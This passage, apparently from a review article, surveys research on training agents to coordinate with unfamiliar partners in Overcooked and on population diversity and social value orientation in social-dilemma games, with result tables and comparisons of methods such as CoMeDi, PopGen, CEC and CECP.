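TrajeDi and MEP can reward trivial differences, such as different routes round the kitchen. CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, instead looks for partners that fail with the existing ones. It adds one partner at a time, training each new policy π to maximise

J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × M(π, π*).

The first term rewards π for playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalises it for playing well with π*, the existing partner with which it is most compatible. In Coordination Ring, if the first partner goes clockwise, a second clockwise partner gains little because it also plays well with the first. An anticlockwise partner avoids the penalty.

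A policy can also avoid the penalty by sabotaging the game, as the cook does when its partner ignores a misplaced plate. Training with such policies teaches the cooperator to expect behaviour that no sensible partner would show.

The third term, M, discourages this sabotage through *mixed-play*. Each mixed-play game starts with a random number of steps in which actions come from either the policy's copy or the existing partner. The game then switches without warning to ordinary self-play, and only the reward after the switch counts. A cook that sees an unexpected move may be about to play with its copy, so sabotage would reduce its reward.

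Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in a game in which two players move along a line of five spaces and earn a reward for landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player sabotaged 16 per cent of games with the existing partner by deliberately stepping off. With β = 0.25, this never happened. At β = 0.5, the policy also earned the maximum of 2.0 with a copy of itself. At β = 1, the new policy partly copied the old convention, which reduced diversity and led to a perfect score in 24 per cent of games with the existing partner.

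The researchers then had 25 people play Coordination Ring with four agents. The average score was 3.68 with CoMeDi, 2.48 with a version of CoMeDi that left out mixed-play, 2.24 with a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 with self-play. With an expert human partner, it was 3.25. The gap between the first two scores is good evidence that training partners need to act in good faith as well as differ. The study did not include FCP or MEP, so it does not show whether CoMeDi works better with people than those methods do.

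It also gives a rough idea of how varied people are. CoMeDi's population had eight conventions, the first of which came from ordinary self-play. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention most often, three the eighth and two the third. But nobody followed a single convention throughout, so knowing the alternatives could help the cooperator even with people who shared a preference. These counts may also reflect people adjusting to the agent.

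### Strategies written by a language model

The partners in FCP, MEP and CoMeDi are all trained on the game's reward, but people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is quicker to make. All of FCP's partners make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and the FCP agent spoils it.

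PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues released in October 2026, can create partners with such preferences because it does not train them on the reward. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a description of the game and proposes more strategies than needed, with an estimated probability for each, which encourages it to include unusual ones.
2. The model combines the candidates into a smaller set of the best.
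3. For each strategy, it writes a program that chooses a cook's actions.
4. A vision-language model watches recordings of the program at play and judges whether it follows the strategy.
5. If too few recordings match, another language model diagnoses the fault and the first one rewrites the program. This continues for up to five attempts, and PopGen keeps the best.

Writing a program took about 8 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner on a reward function written by a language model. The cooperator then trains by reinforcement learning with the finished programs as partners and, as in MEP, is paired more often with the difficult ones.

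Teiletche and colleagues tested cooperators with four unfamiliar partners, which they programmed by hand for one large kitchen that is not among the standard five. Each population came from four programs or four self-play runs, and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) used three checkpoints from each run. The pair also earned points for completing parts of the task. The table shows the average reward over five runs.

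| Stranger | PopGen | CoMeDi | Finished self-play partners | FCP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fills the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Fills and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 | 34 |

PopGen has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from one stranger, and CoMeDi did better with the two that served soup. PopGen's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 59 around its average of 121. CoMeDi's standard deviation was 31, so the ranges overlap. In three other games, PopGen had the highest average with all 12 strangers, though its lead over CoMeDi in the landmark game was again small compared with the spread.

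FCP's scores of 0 are weak evidence of how it performs with well-trained partners. After training, pairs of self-play agents in this experiment mostly fetched onions and filled pots, and deliveries made up 0 per cent of their recorded actions in all 20 runs. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety, but agents that never serve soup have not learned the whole game. In 2021, FCP's partners trained for a billion steps and came from 32 runs, compared with four in this experiment.

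A further experiment gives clearer evidence about the number of partners. Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct PopGen partners, and generated five new populations for each number. They kept the training budget the same and used copies where necessary to fill the eight places in every training pool, so a cooperator with two distinct partners met four copies of each.

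Every cooperator trained with only one or two distinct partners failed almost completely with at least one stranger. With three or more partners, the reward with the worst stranger was higher, averaging up to 39. Adding a fourth partner raised the average reward across all four strangers by 34 per cent, after which it levelled off. Semantic diversity, the average difference between the strategies' descriptions, also changed little after the fourth partner.

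Because the budget was fixed, extra training cannot explain the improvement. A larger set probably helps because it is more likely to include both partners that fill pots and partners that serve, so the cooperator learns to do whichever job is left. But the number of partners and their diversity rose together, so the experiment does not show whether three very different partners are better than three similar ones. The threshold of three or four may also be specific to this test, in which two strangers only filled pots and two only served. Cooperating with people who change their minds, or in a kitchen with more jobs, could require training with more partners.

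PopGen has not been tested with people. Its cooperators also played in the same kitchen where they had learned, and Zhang and colleagues found that FCP, MEP and CoMeDi agents trained in one kitchen failed in new ones.

### More diversity, worse coordination

Beyond the first few partners, more diversity can be harmful. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, created Overcooked partners with quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites. Their population had the highest behavioural diversity of those they compared, but the cooperator trained with it did worse with unfamiliar partners. Several measures of diversity predicted success poorly. A better predictor was how well the cooperator learned from a population to infer what its partner was doing.

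This fits the two-direction example, where partners are useful only if the cooperator learns to tell them apart. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained this ability directly in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*. Their method, TALENTS, sorts recorded play into types of strategy and trains a cooperator to respond to each. During a game, TALENTS predicts the partner's next action under every type and gives more weight to the types that predict well. It never rules out the others, so it can adjust if the partner changes strategy.

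In a harder version of Overcooked, TALENTS averaged 547 points with unfamiliar agents in a ring-shaped kitchen, compared with 90 for a cooperator trained only to do well with a varied population. TALENTS also scored higher in a study that recruited 119 people. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, however, the simpler cooperator scored 70 points with unfamiliar agents and TALENTS scored 28. The researchers suggest that adapting to many kinds of partner is less useful there because the kitchen already fixes each cook's job.

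## Overcooked: varied partners or varied kitchens

A cook that trains with many partners encounters more conventions and more situations. One partner leaves plates on odd counters and another stands in front of the pot, so the cook ends up in situations it would never reach with a copy of itself. If varied partners help mainly because they produce unfamiliar situations, varied kitchens could do the same without a population of partners.

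### Kitchens and partners varied separately

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied the two kinds of variety in separate experiments. They used four games: Overcooked, the team game Capture the Flag, a traffic game in which eight agents must reach their goals without colliding, and HarvestPatch, in which six agents pick apples that stop regrowing in any patch the agents strip bare.

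In the first experiment, each agent trained only with copies of itself, in 1 to 10,000 randomly generated environments. The researchers then tested it, again with its own copies, in 100 new ones. These are the average rewards in Overcooked over ten training runs:

| Training kitchens | Reward in training kitchens | Reward in new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 346 | 3 |
| 100 | 352 | 103 |
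| 1,000 | 297 | 245 |
| 10,000 | 284 | 274 |

Agents trained in ten kitchens or fewer were almost useless in a new one. Agents trained in 10,000 kitchens performed nearly as well in new kitchens as in familiar ones, but the extra training kitchens lowered their reward in familiar ones by about a fifth.

McKee and colleagues also paired agents from different populations in a kitchen familiar to all of them. Agents that had trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens scored highest. This was an early sign that training in varied kitchens can also help agents work with unfamiliar partners.

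The second experiment kept to a single environment and varied the number of agents that learned together. To measure a population's diversity, the researchers introduced *expected action variation*. It compares two agents' action probabilities in the same state,

distance = ½ × Σ | π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s) |, summed over all actions a,

and averages the result over states and pairs of agents. If one agent goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.8. McKee and colleagues describe the score as roughly the probability that two randomly chosen agents will act differently. This is exact only for deterministic agents. Two agents that both toss a coin act differently half the time, but their distance is 0.

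| Agents in the population | Expected action variation in Overcooked | Reward with agents from other populations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 264 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 281 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 303 |

Populations of four and eight did significantly better than single agents, but the differences among populations of two, four and eight were not significant. In Capture the Flag, ratings rose from 751 for a single agent to 1,123 for a population of eight, which gives the population of eight an expected score of about 90 per cent in matches between them. Larger populations brought no benefit in the traffic game or HarvestPatch.

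The amount of diversity does not explain which games benefited. Populations of eight had a diversity score of 0.49 in HarvestPatch, where rewards did not improve, and 0.44 in Capture the Flag, where performance did. McKee and colleagues did not test whether an agent trained in many kitchens still gains from training with many partners.

### Failures without a clash of conventions

An agent can fail with a stranger even when their conventions do not conflict. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and must name the animal.

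Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the number is odd or even. But in self-play, Alice settles on one button, so Bob learns about only two bulbs and fails with an Alice who prefers another button. A Bob trained with a randomly acting Alice guessed perfectly with every partner.

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in each of the five standard kitchens. They then trained another ten with extra starting positions. Ten times during training, they let every pair of these agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play games from randomly chosen saved states. The agents never trained with each other, so they could not develop a shared convention.

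| Kitchen | Self-play: with own copy | Self-play: with strangers | Extra starting states: with own copy | Extra starting states: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the five kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with new partners. In the other three, the extra starting states considerably raised scores with new partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations, which makes the game a poor test of coordination.

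The gap between agents' scores with copies of themselves and with unfamiliar partners shrank by almost 90 per cent in Forced Coordination and by more than half in Counter Circuit. It shrank by only 40 per cent in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where cooks most obviously need to agree on which direction to move.

The extra starting states came from games between different agents, so the agents trained on them may also have learned about other conventions. A cook that usually moves clockwise can learn to continue anticlockwise if it starts in the middle of an anticlockwise game. Varied environments may have a similar effect. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes them as a way to elicit different behaviour from partners. Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar conventions are therefore hard to separate in practice.

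### A partner that sometimes acts at random

Random actions also lead to unfamiliar situations, and they do not require a second convention. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, used them in a method called E3T. Its training partner is a mixture of the agent's own current policy and a policy that chooses uniformly among all actions:

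partner = (1 − ε) × own policy + ε × random policy

With ε = 0.5 and six possible actions, a partner whose own policy would choose "up" with probability 1 does so with probability 0.5 + 0.5/6, or about 58 per cent. The agent also learns to predict its partner's next action from the last five steps, and uses the prediction to choose its own action.

When paired with agents that imitate human players, E3T averaged 114 points across the five kitchens, compared with 90 for MEP and 72 for Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), both of which train a population of partners. An E3T agent took 1.9 hours to train, compared with 17.9 hours for MEP and 7.6 for FCP.

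Yan and colleagues also tried the random actions without the prediction module in a three-player football attack. Teams trained by ordinary self-play scored in 79 per cent of games, but mixed teams of players from different training runs scored in only 7 per cent. With random actions during training, teams that had trained together scored in 76 per cent of games and mixed teams in 49 per cent. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to play much better with strangers without a varied population to train with.

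In Overcooked, both random actions and prediction improved average results with unfamiliar agents, and combining them worked best. In Coordination Ring, rewards rose and then fell as the amount of randomness (ε) increased, peaking at ε = 0.3 with trained partners and 0.5 with agents that imitate humans. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, random actions lowered the reward, and Yan and colleagues set ε to 0.

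### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues redesigned Overcooked so that agents could not succeed just by having experienced every situation. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only their surroundings, the required recipe varies, and in the new test kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. The other has to find out from its partner, and the cooks lose points for delivering the wrong soup.

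There are three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a larger version. In *Grounded Coordination*, the informed cook can press a button that shows both cooks the recipe, but pressing it incurs a penalty. *Test-Time Protocol* has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. In *Demo Cook*, the informed cook can show its partner the recipe by putting the right ingredient into the pot.

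The table gives agents' average scores with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method. Other-Play is a form of self-play that swaps interchangeable ingredients during training, so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary differences between the ingredients.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Extra starting states | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
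| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the first four kitchens, self-play agents earned between 145 and 194 points when paired with copies of themselves, so they had learned the game. They had also invented private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to signal a recipe. Extra starting states cannot solve the problem these codes create with new partners, for whom the same ingredient on the same counter may mean something different.

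FCP did best in these four kitchens, which suggests that varied partners provide a benefit that varied situations do not. But its scores were low and varied widely between pairings. FCP agents paired with their own copies also scored much lower than self-play agents paired with theirs. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger partner population might have helped.

In Demo Cook, an ingredient in the pot has a natural meaning, so the cooks do not need to agree on a code. Extra starting states tripled the score in the simple version, and FCP did worst in both versions.

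### Self-play across many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether varied environments could replace varied partners altogether. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent by self-play in a new environment each episode.

The first test used the Dual Destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid and earn 3 points each per step while they occupy different green squares. Every step deducts 1 point. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so pairs trained by self-play settle on an arbitrary rule, such as red going up and blue going down. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but only on that grid.

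CEC moves the squares and the starting positions every episode, so a rule like "red goes up" rarely works, but "take the square your partner is not heading for" works almost everywhere. On the fixed grid, which it had never seen, the CEC agent scored 0.931 out of 1 with unfamiliar partners. A perfect player would score 0.955 there, because it needs three steps to reach its square. CEC significantly outperformed self-play and FCP, even though both of those had trained on the test grid. On 100 new grids, CEC scored 0.966 and FCP failed.

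CEC had more difficulty when the task had more solutions. When Jha and colleagues added a pair of pink squares that gave the same reward as the green ones, CEC scored only 0.404 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed grid, compared with 0.251 for FCP and 0.083 for self-play. Varied environments still gave the best results, but they did not ensure that strangers would pick the same solution.

Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of Overcooked's five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. All agents trained for 3 billion steps, with six runs per method. CEC agents never trained in the five standard kitchens, but on average they did better there with unfamiliar partners than self-play, FCP and E3T agents that had trained in them.

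In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T earned no reward. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences such as "move to the third cell and interact" instead of the general task of cooking and serving. CEC earned rewards in these kitchens, but they used the same five sets of walls as its training kitchens.

Extra training in one standard kitchen raised CEC's scores there but lowered them in the new kitchens. CEC also needed a network with memory, without which agents failed to learn even Dual Destination.

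The researchers then recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC earned significantly more with them than FCP did, but less than E3T, which had the advantage of having trained in the test kitchen when CEC had not.

CEC, which was trained only in varied kitchens, did not score highest, but people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way may lower the score, especially when a person is following a poor strategy.

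The researchers' attempt to add varied partners to CEC failed. CEC averaged 131 points with strangers in the five standard kitchens, while a combination of CEC and E3T's random actions averaged 28. The combination also earned about half as much as CEC after the same number of training steps. They think it needed a larger network and more training, so the result does not show that varied partners are harmful once kitchens vary.

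### Varying kitchens and partners together

Zhang and colleagues successfully combined varied partners with varied kitchens in November 2026, using Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They describe it as the first method to do so, although *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) had already introduced a method that selects kitchens and partners together. That earlier method used 6,000 generated kitchens and outperformed competing methods when paired with an agent that imitates human play in five unfamiliar kitchens.

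CECP first trains six partners separately by self-play, each across many generated kitchens. It then trains a cooperator with frozen copies of these partners from early, middle and late in their training, as in FCP, but again across many kitchens.

Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP in a foraging task. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The four methods they compared cover all combinations of one or many environments with one or many partners:

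| Training environments | Trained with own copies | Trained with varied partners |
|---|---|---|
| One | Self-play: failed when the goals moved | FCP: failed when the goals moved |
| Many | CEC: coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners | CECP: coped with both |

When both the partner and the goal positions were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. A likely reason is that moving the goals does not remove every convention. "Meet at the upper goal" and "meet at the lower goal" both work in almost every version of the task, so separately trained agents can learn opposite rules and fail when paired. The difference in scores is the best evidence in these studies that varied partners provide a benefit beyond that of varied environments. This evidence depends on testing new partners and new environments separately, as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement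 Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also does.

In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in them. It also outperformed CEC in 100 new generated kitchens.

73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP scored significantly higher than FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC when playing with people in 2025, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat E3T in a kitchen where E3T had trained.

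### Predicting what happens next

CECP also differs from CEC in training its cooperator to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and the action it is about to take. Both cooks move at once, so an accurate prediction has to account for the partner's move. For instance, if the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the predicted pot should contain one more onion.

Removing this module clearly lowered CECP's scores with strangers. With the module, the cooperator predicted the movements of its partners, including human ones, much better than chance. Zhang and colleagues could also tell from the cooperator's internal activity whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training, and they could tell more reliably as the game went on. They could not tell this from CEC's internal activity.

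The cooperator acts on this difference. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion next to a pot with one onion in it, while a farther pot has two. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearer pot, since the partner is likely to bring the third onion. With a weak partner, it tends to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Zhang and colleagues caution that the network appears to track a partner's general skill more than their specific intentions.

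The prediction module makes CEC and CECP harder to compare, because CECP has both varied partners and prediction, and CEC has neither. CECP also used more training in total, since each of its six partners trained for 3 billion steps before the cooperator started. Comparing CECP with a version of CEC that had the same prediction module and the same total training would show how much the varied partners contribute.

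### Measured diversity of the partners

Zhang and colleagues also measured how diverse each method's partners were, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence among eight agents per method. The figures in brackets are the divergences between the two most similar agents.

| Kitchen | CoMeDi | MEP | FCP | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.222 (0.093) |
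| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.387 (0.151) |
| Coordination Ring | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.245 (0.089) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.308 (0.127) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| All kitchens | 0.429 (0.079) | 0.336 (0.005) | 0.309 (0.067) | 0.299 (0.089) |

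A more diverse partner population does not guarantee a better cooperator. CoMeDi's partners were the most diverse in every kitchen, and CECP's were the least diverse on average across kitchens. Yet CECP's cooperator scored higher, including when paired with people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the difference in diversity was large.

In three of the five kitchens, including both used in the human study, CECP's two most similar partners were closer together than those of any other method. Zhang and colleagues point out that CECP has the highest bracketed figure in the bottom row, which could mean that its population contains fewer near-duplicates, but that row gives only each method's lowest value across the kitchens.

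The methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that diversity is unimportant. CoMeDi's cooperator trained in a single kitchen, while CECP's trained in many and had a network that learned to predict the next state. Either difference could outweigh a benefit from more diverse partners. The scores also describe eight agents per method, whereas CECP's cooperator trained with six agents at three levels of skill, so the scores may miss some of the variety it encountered.

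A fairer test would vary only the partners. The PopGen experiment by Teiletche and colleagues came closer to this. Rewards rose with the number of distinct partners, up to about four.

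## Social dilemmas: populations with different preferences

In the team tasks and in Overcooked, all agents share one reward, so anything that helps the team helps each agent. When each agent has its own reward, one agent can gain at the group's expense. A social dilemma is a situation in which such gains leave the whole group worse off. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

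| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who each maximise their own payoff therefore earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

### Social value orientation

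Psychologists use the term social value orientation (SVO) for a person's preferred division of rewards between self and others. SVO is an angle: 0° is selfish, 45° gives equal weight to both sides, and 90° is purely altruistic. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built it into learning agents. They turn the rewards an agent observes into an angle,

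θ = arctan( average reward of the others / own reward ),

and train the agent to maximise

utility = own reward − w × | SVO − θ |.

The weight w determines how much utility an agent loses when the actual division differs from its target. The table shows the formula applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with w = 3 and angles in radians (45° is 0.785).

| Outcome for the agent | Own and other's payoff | θ | Utility, selfish agent (0°) | Utility, prosocial agent (45°) |
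|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects against a cooperator | 5, 0 | 0° | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3, 3 | 45° | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| Defects against a defector | 1, 1 | 45° | −1.36 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0, 5 | 90° | −4.71 | −2.36 |

The selfish agent does better by defecting whether its partner cooperates or defects, while the prosocial agent does better by matching its partner. With w = 1, however, defecting against a cooperator would give the prosocial agent 4.21, so a weak preference would not change its behaviour.

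Under this formula, an agent with an SVO of 0° loses utility whenever its partner earns anything, which makes it more competitive than selfish. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler formula: own reward × cos(SVO) + others' average reward × sin(SVO). An agent at 0° then values only its own reward, while an agent at 45° maximises the pair's total. The 45° agent cooperates even with a defector, because the pair then earns 5 instead of 2.

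### Apple patches and a polluted river

McKee and colleagues used two five-player games in which each agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it picks. In HarvestPatch, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains immediately, but everyone loses the patch's future apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. In both games, agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it. McKee also used HarvestPatch in the later study of varied environments and populations.

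Each population had 30 agents, and five of them, chosen at random, played together at a time. For each game, the researchers trained twelve uniform populations, four each with an SVO of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's SVO from a normal distribution. The means ranged from 15° to 75° and the standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°, so SVOs varied fairly little within each mixed population. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

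| Population | Average SVO | HarvestPatch: total return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
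| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of equally altruistic agents earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a minority of agents specialised in collecting and took most of the apples, while the rest worked for the group. Even when every agent prefers others to have the reward, some agents have to take it. A population can therefore be behaviourally diverse even when all its agents have the same preferences.

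Because total return doesn't show this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the return of the median agent. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Diversity or a higher average

A mixed population may do well only because its members are more prosocial on average. The best result in Cleanup came from mixed populations with an average of 75°, but the experiments did not include a uniform population at 75°. Such a population might have done equally well, since its agents would be prosocial but still have some incentive to collect apples for themselves.

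Only the two rows at 45° compare mixed and uniform populations with the same average SVO. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 98 more than the uniform ones, which is less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations (236). In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing. The comparison of medians is also inconclusive, because although both kinds average 45° overall, two thirds of the uniform populations were at the extremes of 0° and 90°.

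A regression on the 80 mixed populations better separates the effect of the average SVO from the effect of its spread. Median return rose with the average SVO in both games. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of preferences helped slightly when the average was high (p = 0.03), but the researchers found no such effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). The study therefore provides good evidence that preferences affect return, but its evidence for an effect of variety is weak.

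Recent work also suggests that a population's average preferences affect cooperation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that agents playing Cleanup contributed more as their altruistic preferences were strengthened.

Two other recent studies vary the average preference in a group as well as the diversity of preferences. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares altruistic, selfish and half-and-half groups that share a stock of fish. In simulations with rule-based agents, altruists did best when the fish grew back slowly, and mixed groups typically did best when fish were plentiful. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' success to their greater initial variety, which helped good behaviour emerge through selection. They did not test a uniform group of moderately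 selfish agents, which would have shown whether an intermediate average does as well. In groups of language models, by contrast, smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, and altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five different language models played together as a mixed team, and their results depended on the kind of dilemma. In a river-cleaning game, where one willing agent can clean for everyone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while the others benefited. The mixed team collected more apples than any uniform team except the all-Claude team, but Claude's own return suffered. In a shared orchard, which survives only if nearly every agent holds back, the mixed team exhausted the apples as quickly as the uniform teams of the other four models.

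### Playing with strangers

McKee and colleagues took a high median return as a sign that their agents had learned generally useful policies, but did not test them with unfamiliar partners. Madhushani and colleagues tested this directly. They trained partners with SVOs of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative angle means a preference for others to earn less. They then froze these partners and trained a selfish newcomer with them. Other newcomers trained only with selfish partners.

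The test partners included constant cooperators, constant defectors and players of tit-for-tat, who copy the other player's last move. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates gets 4 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, while a player who defects always gets 2. In Chicken, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The table gives average scores over three training runs, on a scale from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best. As in Fictitious Co-Play, some newcomers also trained with earlier checkpoints of their partners.

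| Game | Varied partners | Selfish partners | Varied partners and checkpoints | Selfish partners and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |

Varied partners helped the newcomer only in Stag Hunt without checkpoints, and the benefit was slight. There, the newcomer learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Variety among partners teaches an agent to adapt only if the best reply differs between partners, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did not. The varied partners in that game either cooperated or defected regardless of what the newcomer did, and defecting is the best reply to both. The newcomer therefore learned to defect against everyone, including tit-for-tat players with whom it could have cooperated.

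The average was not constant in this experiment either, because the varied partners had an average SVO of 30° and the selfish ones 0°.

### Leaving a defector

Agents with purely selfish rewards can learn to cooperate if they can leave a bad partner. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 20 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma above for 20 rounds per episode. Each round has three steps:

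1. Each agent sees its partner's last move and decides whether to stay or leave.
2. If either agent leaves, both enter a pool, and the simulation pairs the agents in the pool at random.
3. Every pair plays one round, and each agent knows only its partner's last move.

When the simulation paired agents at random every round, defection became dominant. When agents could leave their partners, nearly 80 per cent cooperated after 100,000 episodes, and the figure later settled at about 85 per cent. The agents first learned to defect, then learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors. This rule, called Out-for-Tat, is easy to learn because leaving a defector carries no penalty.

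Once this rule had spread, cooperation became worthwhile. Two cooperators that stay together earn 60 per episode, while a defector that exploits one cooperator, loses that partner and then meets only other defectors earns 5 + 19 = 24.

All these agents had the same learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts an agent's estimates, and the same tendency to explore. Lavi (2025) varied both settings to create "curious" and "conservative" agents in *Emergence of Cooperation in Heterogeneous Populations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents*. Leung and Turrini contributed to this student project, which comes from the University of Warwick's undergraduate research showcase. Lavi reports that the mixed population sustained cooperation in the long run. But identical learners had already done so in the original model, and the project's published summary gives no cooperation rates for comparing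 the two.

### The same average with a different spread

Three theoretical studies separate variety from the average more cleanly. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a large population in which each agent has a fixed probability of cooperating during an episode and adjusts it afterwards. Cooperating gives the partner b and costs the agent c, and pairs follow Out-for-Tat. For episodes of two rounds, agents learn to cooperate more when

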